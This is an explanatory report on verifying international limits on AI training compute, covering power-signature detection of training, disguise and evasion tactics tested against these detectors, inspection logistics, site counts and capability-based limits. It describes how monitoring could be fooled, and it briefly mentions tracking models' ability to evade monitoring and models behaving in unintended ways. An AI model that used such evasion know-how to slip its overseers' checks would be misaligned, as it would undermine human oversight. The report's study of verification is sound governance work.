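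Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that developers want this because it makes training more stable. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya also treats training as a separate problem, and suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready.

A second disagreement is unresolved. According to the draft, a state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid detection every time, because inspectors need to catch it only once. Commenters objected that this works only if an alarm reliably means cheating. Under the draft's proposal, software agents would judge whether a job served a forbidden purpose, and they will sometimes be wrong. A state could keep its violations rare enough to pass for errors and wait for the inspectors to get used to ignoring alarms.

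False alarms are a serious objection at this scale. If inspectors check 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand, they will have ten false alarms every day. Investigating each one would exhaust both sides, but dismissing them all could let real cheating go undetected. Cankaya calls for tests to find the typical causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure in which inspectors investigate more closely in steps until they establish either a fault or bad intent. The draft does not specify that procedure.

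This objection is much stronger against bans on particular uses of AI than against a limit on large training runs. Enforcing a ban on uses means judging, for example, whether a chatbot's answer helped someone commit fraud, and any judge makes mistakes. Checking whether a job used an approved model, or whether it was training at all, is mostly a matter of comparing numbers, and engineers could measure and reduce the errors before an agreement took effect. Neither side can settle the argument until someone builds the system and measures its false-alarm rate.

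### Telling training from inference by power use

Inspectors could also try to recognise the type of work from outside the chip, without re-running anything. During inference, when a chip serves a user, it runs data forward through the model once. During training, it does the same, then works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use briefly drops. Training therefore produces a repeating pattern in power use that inference normally lacks.

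In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether the sensors already built into Nvidia chips can show when a chip is training a machine-learning model. They recorded power, temperature, memory use and six other readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, and trained a program to classify the runs. The program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of the other work and missing about 1 per cent of the training.

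They then spent five rounds devising disguises and retraining the program to recognise them. When the evader could study the program's inner workings and used a disguise that was new to the program, it detected only 43 to 87 per cent of the training. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on several chips at once, because the traffic between the chips also revealed it. But these readings pass through software that the operator controls. A hostile operator could send false ones, so the method would need tamper-resistant chips or firmware.

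An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The program detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of them, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power during an update raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

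Both programs learned from examples of training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors instead record the signature of each approved workload and investigate anything that does not match. They expect a few popular models to account for a large share of AI computing, so a short list of signatures might cover much of it. A signature would not reveal what users were asking about, since questions on sport and on cybersecurity produce much the same activity. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that the method could not detect forbidden uses of an approved model.

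In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a chip's supply current can reveal undeclared training, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. A program that had learned only the declared work, inference and idling, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but only about half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time.

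The main danger is a bad reference recording. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the program raises an alarm whenever the chip does that work, and the inspectors soon notice the mistake. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. A silent failure can occur if the operator runs some training during the recording, because the program can then classify training as normal and raise no alarm. The remedies are to control how the recording is made and to test the program occasionally with work that resembles the hidden training it should catch.

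An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. For instance, the alarm was on almost the whole time the chip was doing undeclared scientific computing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which leads to questions but is not yet a finding of cheating.

Installing a probe on every chip would be a large job, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one power meter for a whole site could detect training instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange updates, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. In simulations, their method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a main training run. The meter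 had to take only two readings a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each period would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over 24 hours and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent for the whole day. Their best disguise hid 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test caught 87 per cent of these disguised runs within a day. In a small real experiment, the disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same training result by 93 per cent. Other work with a regular rhythm, including some ordinary inference, can also trigger the alarm.

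None of these experiments took place in a working data centre with thousands of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, as did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million parameters. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips at a time, and the site-wide results come from simulated power data. These results are good evidence that training produces a recognisable pattern of power use, but weaker evidence that a state with billions of dollars to spend could not hide it.

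The sensors can also expose the host's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical emissions to recover a model's design and parameters, and other work that reconstructed users' text. An operator might reasonably refuse a probe that takes ten million readings a second, but Gargiulo and Kulp's program worked almost as well with 256 times fewer. The site-wide meter needs so few readings that it would reveal much less. An agreement could limit how often a sensor takes readings and let the host examine it.

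### How much work a power meter can rule out

Power readings could help with chip-hour accounting too, since every calculation uses energy, but the energy per calculation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found a 25-fold range on an Nvidia A100. Most of this came from the number format, because calculations with longer, more precise numbers use far more energy. The values of the numbers also changed energy use by a factor of nearly two, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

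An operator could exploit this by doing the declared work cheaply and spending the energy it saved on hidden work. Two things limit how much it can hide: the energy that the inspectors cannot account for, and the chip time that the declared work leaves free. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. With the A100 measurements, and assuming that inspectors have checked the number format of the declared work, the hidden work can be at most the smaller of these two amounts:

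- energy limit: 2.13*h* + 0.26
- time limit: 2(1 − *h*)

Both are fractions of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The time limit includes a 2 because hidden work in a shorter number format can run twice as fast. The limits meet when *h* is 0.42, and the hidden work could then reach 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues built a real schedule that hid work equal to 0.41 of that capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have.

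Inspectors can do better by combining the meter with other checks. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the worst case to 0.34, but only if inspectors also knew the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays at about 1. With further assumptions about what the hidden work is and how much power the chip uses at rest, it falls to 0.059. If that held for every chip at the 5,000-chip site, it would still leave room for hidden work equivalent to 212,000 chip-hours a month at full speed. A power meter can therefore support the accounts, but inspectors could not draw them up from its readings alone.

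### Making forbidden work impractical

Inspectors would have less to find out if the hardware could not do the forbidden work. One proposal is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a large training run have to exchange updates to the whole model, while chips that serve users mainly receive questions and send back text. An agreement could split the chips in a hall into groups, each big enough to run a model, and allow only slow links between the groups.

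For a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes and would take 27 minutes to cross a link of one gigabit a second. A training run that needed 100,000 such exchanges would take five years to complete them. The same link could carry about 25,000 chatbot replies a second, at five kilobytes each.

Inspectors would check the limit by tracing the cables, examining the devices that slow the traffic and looking for unlisted links. They would learn how the site is wired but nothing about its models. An operator might still try to send data by radio or through the power lines. In the forum version of the draft, Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, sending one set of updates would take 50 years.

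Developers can train with less frequent or smaller exchanges of data, so a speed limit slows distributed training but does not prevent it. The groups of chips also have to be small enough that none could train a forbidden model by itself, but the largest models need many chips just to run. The limit would also slow scientific simulations that depend on fast connections. If an agreement allowed training across several data centres, Cankaya suggests sampling the traffic between them at times the operator cannot predict. Cankaya expects such training to be rare because single sites are becoming so large.

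Switching chips off is cruder and much easier to verify. If inspectors disconnect the power cables and seal them, the chips cannot compute, and inspectors don't need to examine any software. Leaving the chips idle is harder to verify because idle power use varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 using between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had been doing before. Across 5,000 similar chips, that difference is about 0.17 MW, enough to run about 140 H100s unnoticed, whereas a disconnected hall should draw no power. The owner loses the use of the disconnected chips, but could have them running again soon after breaking the seals.

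### What a visit of a few days could establish

Inspectors who spend five days at the 5,000-chip site can observe 600,000 of the 10.8 million chip-hours in a quarter, or less than 6 per cent. Before they arrive, the operator could pause any job it wants to hide. Watching the chips during a visit therefore gives little evidence about the rest of the quarter, unless the visit is a surprise and the inspectors reach the machines before anyone can change the job.

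In that time, inspectors can confirm that chips are disconnected, trace the links between groups of chips, and compare the operator's job records with its electricity bills. They can interview staff. Baker and colleagues count this among the few methods that are ready to use, although its value depends on how well people lie. With access to a trusted cluster, inspectors could also re-run a stretch of declared training from saved copies of the model. A match would support the operator's account of that run, but would not show that the chips had done nothing else.

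Anything that covers the time between visits needs equipment on site:

| Method | State in late 2026 | What has to stay on site |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Uses existing equipment | Seals, and preferably a power meter |
| Re-running inference | Works in experiments | Network taps, stored records and a sealed room |
| Re-running training | Proposal, with unsolved problems | Saved copies of models, training data and a trusted cluster |
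| Recognising training from power use | Tested on single chips and in simulations | Current probes or a site-wide meter |
| Recognising training from the chips' own readings | Tested on up to eight chips | Tamper-resistant chips or firmware |
| Limiting links between groups | Proposal | Speed-limiting devices and guarded cabling |

Setting up the power sensors could take most of a visit. Kimpson found that a reference recorded in one short session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same declared inference on other days. Inspectors would therefore need to record each declared workload in several sessions, and return whenever the operator introduced a new one. At a site that keeps its chips running, inspectors would use visits mainly to install the monitoring equipment and, later, to check that nobody has interfered with it.

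## How many sites would an agreement cover, and how does its scope decide that?

Inspectors would have to install this equipment and keep checking it at every site the agreement covers. There could be about fifty such sites or, in principle, more than a hundred thousand, depending on how the parties define a covered site.

### Counting the sites

The most detailed public record of large AI data centres comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch estimates each site's size from satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build data centres. In late 2026 the record covered 99 sites, whose computers could draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW) in total. Cooling and other overheads raise that to 20.4 GW, almost twice New York City's peak demand.

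SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest, with a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The five largest together hold about 4.9 million. Some of the 99 draw less than 50 MW, but even 50 MW is about eight times what the 5,000-chip site in the earlier examples would need.

Epoch counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart. Many of its 99 sites are campuses, so inspectors would have to enter well over 99 buildings to inspect every site.

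In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 of these sites, which held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. A separate Epoch database lists more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers, but some of them may be at the same sites, and neither database is complete.

Estimates for data centres of all kinds are older and rougher. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW. After three years of heavy construction, the number is probably much higher. The total including smaller data centres depends on the minimum size counted.

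The stock of chips is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, a year in which the world's stock tripled. Perhaps 16 million were running by then, since installation takes a few months. Inspectors would also have to account for the other four million, whether they were in warehouses, on lorries or in half-built halls.

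The number of sites depends strongly on their size. If the mapped sites hold 44 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, about 11 million are elsewhere. The stock has grown since the end of 2025, so this example assumes 15 million, which may still be too low. Those would fill 3,000 sites of 5,000 each, 15,000 sites of 1,000 each, or 150,000 sites of 100 each.

Each of these figures is a maximum, because real sites differ in size. For instance, there can be at most 150,000 sites with at least 100 H100-equivalents each, and every site with more than 100 leaves fewer chips for the others. The true number is probably much lower, because large companies keep their chips in large halls. Even so, an agreement that covered sites with as few as 100 chips could plausibly include tens of thousands of places, most of which would never appear in a satellite survey.

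### Power limits, chip limits and the activities covered

An agreement could define a covered site by its power supply or by its chips. A power threshold of 10 MW would include a large bank's data centre with no AI chips but miss a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 MW. Lowering the threshold to 5 MW would include that cluster, but also many more banks' data centres. It would still miss a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which needs only 1.2 MW.

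A fixed power limit also becomes laxer every year, because newer chips do more work per watt.

A limit on chips avoids both problems, but the parties would have to agree how much each kind of chip counts towards it. Epoch AI compares chips by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which uses short, imprecise numbers, but warns that a chip's usefulness depends on the job. The conversion matters most when the limit is low. By Epoch AI's measure, an Nvidia B200 is worth a little over two H100s, so one standard server with eight B200s exceeds a limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

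Covering only newly made chips could make the inspectors' work much easier. Scher and colleagues reject this because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. One per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, which is more than most developers have. Chips sold before the agreement could support a very large secret project for years.

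If an agreement restricted only training, inspectors would still have to visit sites whose operators say they only run chatbots, to check that the chips there were not training a model.

Inspectors would also have to visit sites unrelated to chatbots. Epoch's estimates suggest that the five developers with the most computing used less than half of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025. Many of the remaining chips are used to recommend posts and adverts, or for work on images, biology and robotics. Third-party estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its AI computing to recommend content and adverts. Inspectors checking a limit on training frontier models would have to rule out such training on those chips as well.

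If the agreement restricted inference too, the minimum size could fall much further. If a dangerous model could run on a laptop, the number of data centres would no longer be a good measure of the size of the task. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop training before dangerous models exist. Once they exist, an agreement would also have to control their use, which would require more intrusive checks.

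### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines limits on clusters with limits on training. It would require states to keep clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities, and it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit the draft calls the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

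Sixteen H100s would reach the 10²² FLOP threshold in about a week and the 10²⁴ threshold in about two years. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that developers get half of a chip's peak speed, or 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100. At that rate, 16 chips would do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² FLOP in 625,000 seconds.

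The same calculation for other cluster sizes gives these times:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 5,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

The times in the table assume a high computing speed. The earlier examples assumed higher-precision numbers and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, and at that speed the times would be two and a half times as long. Sixteen chips would then need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

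Either way, someone with 16 H100s in an unmonitored basement could carry out a run that needed approval without getting it. The cluster limit does much more to prevent banned runs, because a cheat with one small cluster would need years to finish one, and other parties would have that time to find out.

The draft sets the Strict Threshold below the training compute of some models already in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The parties could change both thresholds later.

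In the middle band, inspectors would also have to check that approved runs used only approved training methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest banned research. A state with many medium-sized projects might therefore need more inspectors with a technical background than a state with one huge data centre that only served users.

### Splitting a training run across sites

The times in the table assume that each cluster works alone. If a state could link 100 unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s, it would have 1,600 chips and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $50 million, a small sum for a government prepared to spend billions.

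In a larger example from Scher and Thiergart, a forbidden run needs 100,000 H100s. If 20 sites with 5,000 chips each could share the run, inspectors would need to cover every site of that size instead of only the few largest. They think a determined state would split the run even if doing so made it 30 per cent more expensive.

When several sites train one model together, each usually keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites combine their changes so the copies stay identical. Google trained its early Gemini models this way across several data centres, over its own fast network. The chips were in groups of 4,096, and outside estimates for the largest of these models range from 12 to 19 groups, or roughly 50,000 to 78,000 chips.

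Commercial developers have since gone further. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater site in Atlanta, now one of the five largest in Epoch's record, to a sister site in Wisconsin by a dedicated fibre network, so that both could work on the same training run. This shows that distance is no great obstacle for a rich developer, but it is weaker evidence about small hidden clusters, because these sites are huge and well known, with excellent connections.

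Clusters with poor connections can still train a model together by exchanging updates less often. In the earlier example of a speed-limited link, the 100,000 exchanges in a training run took five years. If each site instead trained its own copy for 500 steps before sharing the result, the sites would need only 200 exchanges, which the same link could carry in less than four days. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need extra steps or produce a slightly worse model.

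Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the successful attempts, is even easier to spread across sites. Most of the chips only generate attempts, which is inference, and need an updated copy of the model from time to time. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way on computers around the world. The company started from an existing model, and its training run was far smaller than a frontier developer's.

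Neither case proves that hundreds of tiny clusters could train a frontier model in secret. Memory is one obstacle. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, and ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so a cluster of that size has only enough memory to train a model of roughly 80 billion parameters. Larger models would need more memory-efficient methods or would have to be split between clusters that constantly exchanged data. A state would also have to prevent the people at all those sites from revealing the work.

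A cautious inspectorate still could not ignore small sites, because it would not know how well the other side's engineers had solved these problems. A state that had solved them would have good reason not to publish its solutions. If the agreement covered only sites with more than 5,000 chips, the obvious way to cheat would be to build many sites with 4,900 chips each.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

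Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing, by improving the model's design, training data and training procedure. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. By that estimate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken a little over 1,000 in 2024.

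To keep the same level of ability out of reach, an agreement would have to lower its minimum size at the same rate. A limit of 5,000 chips would have to fall to about 1,700 after one year, 560 after two, and 16 after a little more than five. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

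Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Yearly revisions to an agreement's limits could keep up with a slow decline in the computing needed, but a single discovery of this kind might make thousands of exempt sites relevant within months.

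MIRI's draft would restrict some AI research as well as training, because the limits could stay where they were if nobody improved the algorithms. Inspectors could not check a research ban by counting chips, so Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

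On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Claude needs. He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects AI systems to speed up that progress as they take over more of the research.

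Governments have used the figure 10²⁶ to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Anthropic called it a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish says a rule based on 10²⁶ alone could miss some very capable models. He thinks the lower figure would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

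A cluster of 5,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months on the faster estimate in the table, and in 19 months on the slower one. A hidden site of that size could therefore do as much computing as went into some of the leading models of 2026. Its operators would also need Anthropic's algorithms and data, which are secret but far easier to steal than 5,000 chips.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous user of the forum LessWrong called Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing. Some proposals would let developers publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were already watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. Another user replied that Anthropic had spoken of "most" models, and that its largest ones may well have used more computing. Both points seem right. The disclosure undermines a limit of 10²⁶ much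 more than MIRI's limit, which is a hundred times lower.

It also shows how little computing good models needed in 2026, but not how fast that amount is falling. The best new figures on the rate of progress come from OpenAI, which published a measure of how badly its models predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More chips and better data may have contributed, along with better algorithms. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, tests of the models' abilities showed no acceleration of that size, and researchers disagree about why.

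### The case for covering only the largest sites

Some researchers would instead cover as few sites as possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would concentrate on the largest training runs. Only five to ten companies could afford these, and each would carry out one or two a year. The threshold would rise over time so that it still affected only the most advanced systems.

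Belfield's argument depends on the size of future training runs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the trend continued, a leading run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 GW of power. Nobody could hide such a project, and only the richest companies and states could pay for it. Smaller developers would have no paperwork, and the cost of compliance would be trivial for a company spending billions of dollars on one model.

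The way companies buy and use chips gives this approach some support. Epoch found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, so an agreement could reach most of that capacity through five owners. Epoch also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

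Concentration may increase among the users of chips too. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that if they quadrupled their computing every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, of how a fairly small difference in growth could leave two companies using most of the chips that inspectors want to see.

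Size might continue to matter even as algorithms improve, because the developer with the most chips can use the better algorithms too and so stays ahead. Scher and Thiergart accept that if an agreement is concerned only with the most capable models at any given time, it may be enough to watch those with the most computing power. They describe an easy case in which inspectors would need to cover only the world's 50 largest data centres, but they consider it less likely than one in which inspectors have to cover many more.

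Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what is dangerous. If the danger lies in being ahead, for instance if the leader's model can defeat everyone else's defences, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If the danger lies in reaching a certain level of ability, as MIRI believes, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. For example, a model that could help make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if a rival had a better model.

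The number of sites also depends on the agreement's purpose. Belfield wants to regulate frontier training while it continues, whereas MIRI wants to stop it. Under a halt, honest developers would no longer advance the frontier with larger runs, and a secret project could catch up using fewer chips each year. The agreement would therefore need to cover smaller and smaller sites.

Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Both have happened to some extent since 2024, and Anthropic's change from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ lowered the threshold, which Belfield had expected to rise. The proposal remains sensible for domestic law, where companies mostly obey and employees can report those that don't. It is a weaker basis for a treaty between rivals, because if the treaty covers only the largest sites, a state can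 put its secret project in medium-sized ones.

A very high threshold might also be hard to negotiate. The five largest sites in Epoch's record are all in the United States. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2. A threshold of 500,000 H100-equivalents would cover several American sites but not Horinger. The US government would be very unlikely to accept that, and a threshold low enough to treat both countries alike would cover many more sites. Inspecting them would take more staff, unless owners moved their chips into fewer places.

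### Limits on what a model can do

All these limits use computing as a substitute for what AI models can do, which is what people worry about. In late 2026, two leading developers discussed whether to limit models' abilities more directly. Under that kind of rule, inspectors would learn much less from counting chips.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

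As a yardstick, OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If it gives the correct one a probability of *p*₁ the first time, *p*₂ the second time and so on, its average loss over *N* predictions is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers measure this after pre-training, before they teach the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

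OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

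Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but objects to basing a limit on loss, partly because loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model after pre-training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

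A developer could also make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, says that changes to the training method could do this at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They think a perplexity limit would be worthwhile, though less so than other ways of slowing development.

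Kaplan's third objection is that developers would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic would rather track a combination of the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Its proposal includes independent evaluators with access to what happens inside the companies.

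An inspector cannot read any of these quantities from a chip's serial number or a building's electricity meter. Two models trained on the same chips for the same time can differ widely in ability, and Claude's developers got three different scores from models with almost identical loss. An inspector who had confirmed every chip-hour at a site would know how much computing went into a model, but would still have to test the model to find out whether it broke the rule.

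According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors would have to be sure that they were testing the right model, and such a test would have to protect both sides' secrets and measure what the agreement is about. They consider the science of such evaluations immature. To compare perplexity, the parties would need a common set of texts that no developer had trained on. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own code, which it could hardly give to competitors.

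A limit on what models can do would also change where inspectors go. A model is a set of files, so inspectors could test it on a secure computer anywhere, and the number of visits would depend on the number of developers and models. That might mean a few dozen tests a year instead of thousands of site visits.

Inspectors would still need the chip count to detect models that nobody had declared. A developer could submit one model for testing and train a better one at another site, and no test would reveal it. To look for unreported training runs, inspectors would have to cover the same small data centres as under a limit on computing.

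## Could inspectors visit every site, and what would a sample of visits show?

Scher and Thiergart consider hundreds or thousands of data centres too many to inspect easily. If the world has 15 million H100-equivalents, they would fill at most 3,000 sites of 5,000 each, or 15,000 sites of 1,000 each. Nuclear inspectors already visit more than a thousand places a year, so inspecting 3,000 sites might be feasible. Much depends on how long each visit takes and how soon inspectors must return.

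### What existing inspectorates do in a year

The IAEA has the largest of these inspectorates. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons, work that the agency calls safeguards. In 2023, according to the IAEA, they carried out 3,136 field verifications at 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, and spent 14,302 days there. The safeguards department had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions. The core group of inspectors numbers just over 275, according to an IAEA brochure.

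The workload has changed little since. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,150 verifications at over 1,380 places, an average of more than two per place. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states for 2025.

The OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, is smaller, with about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis from Uppsala University. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections of chemical plants in 39 countries in 2025. Seventy were at plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's three control lists, and 130 were at plants that make other chemicals. The same inspectors also oversee the destruction of old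 weapons. The organisation plans 210 plant inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but has warned that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries may prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

Rival states have allowed each other far fewer inspections. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 a year. Both sides used all 18 in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and exchanged 1,800 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. At 18 visits a year, inspectors would need 167 years to visit 3,000 data centres. Eighteen inspections a year were enough for New START because the weapons were at a small number of known bases, and each side could also watch the other by satellite.

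### How many inspectors 3,000 sites would need

If four inspectors spent five days at each site once a year, visiting 3,000 sites would take 60,000 person-days. At 150 field days per inspector per year, that would require 400 inspectors. Visiting 15,000 sites would require 2,000.

At the IAEA, 14,302 field days shared among 275 inspectors come to only 52 days each. Inspectors also have to prepare visits, evaluate what they find and keep up their training. Between October 2025 and March 2026, for example, 53 OPCW inspectors spent 984 days on courses, or more than 18 days each. An AI inspectorate with the IAEA's working pattern would need almost three times as many people:

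| | 300 sites | 3,000 sites | 15,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-days, at 20 per visit | 6,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Inspectors, at 150 field days each | 40 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Inspectors, at 52 field days each | 115 | 1,150 | 5,800 |

However, 20 person-days is a long visit. The IAEA averages about 4.6 field days per verification. At that rate, 3,000 visits would take 13,700 days, slightly less than the agency already spends. Whether data-centre inspectors could work that fast depends on their tasks. Two people could check a sample of 50 servers in a little over three days (six or seven person-days). The other 13 or so person-days would go to tracing cables, auditing job records and looking after the monitoring equipment. An inspectorate that only counted chips could therefore be perhaps a third of the size in the table.

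The cost would be large for an inspectorate but small for the AI industry. The IAEA's safeguards budget works out at about €13,300 per field day, including laboratories, cameras and office staff. At that rate, 60,000 days would cost about €800 million a year and 300,000 days about €4 billion. The 15 million H100-equivalents at those sites would have cost more than $450 billion at 2025 prices. An annual levy of about €53 per H100-equivalent would pay for the 60,000 days.

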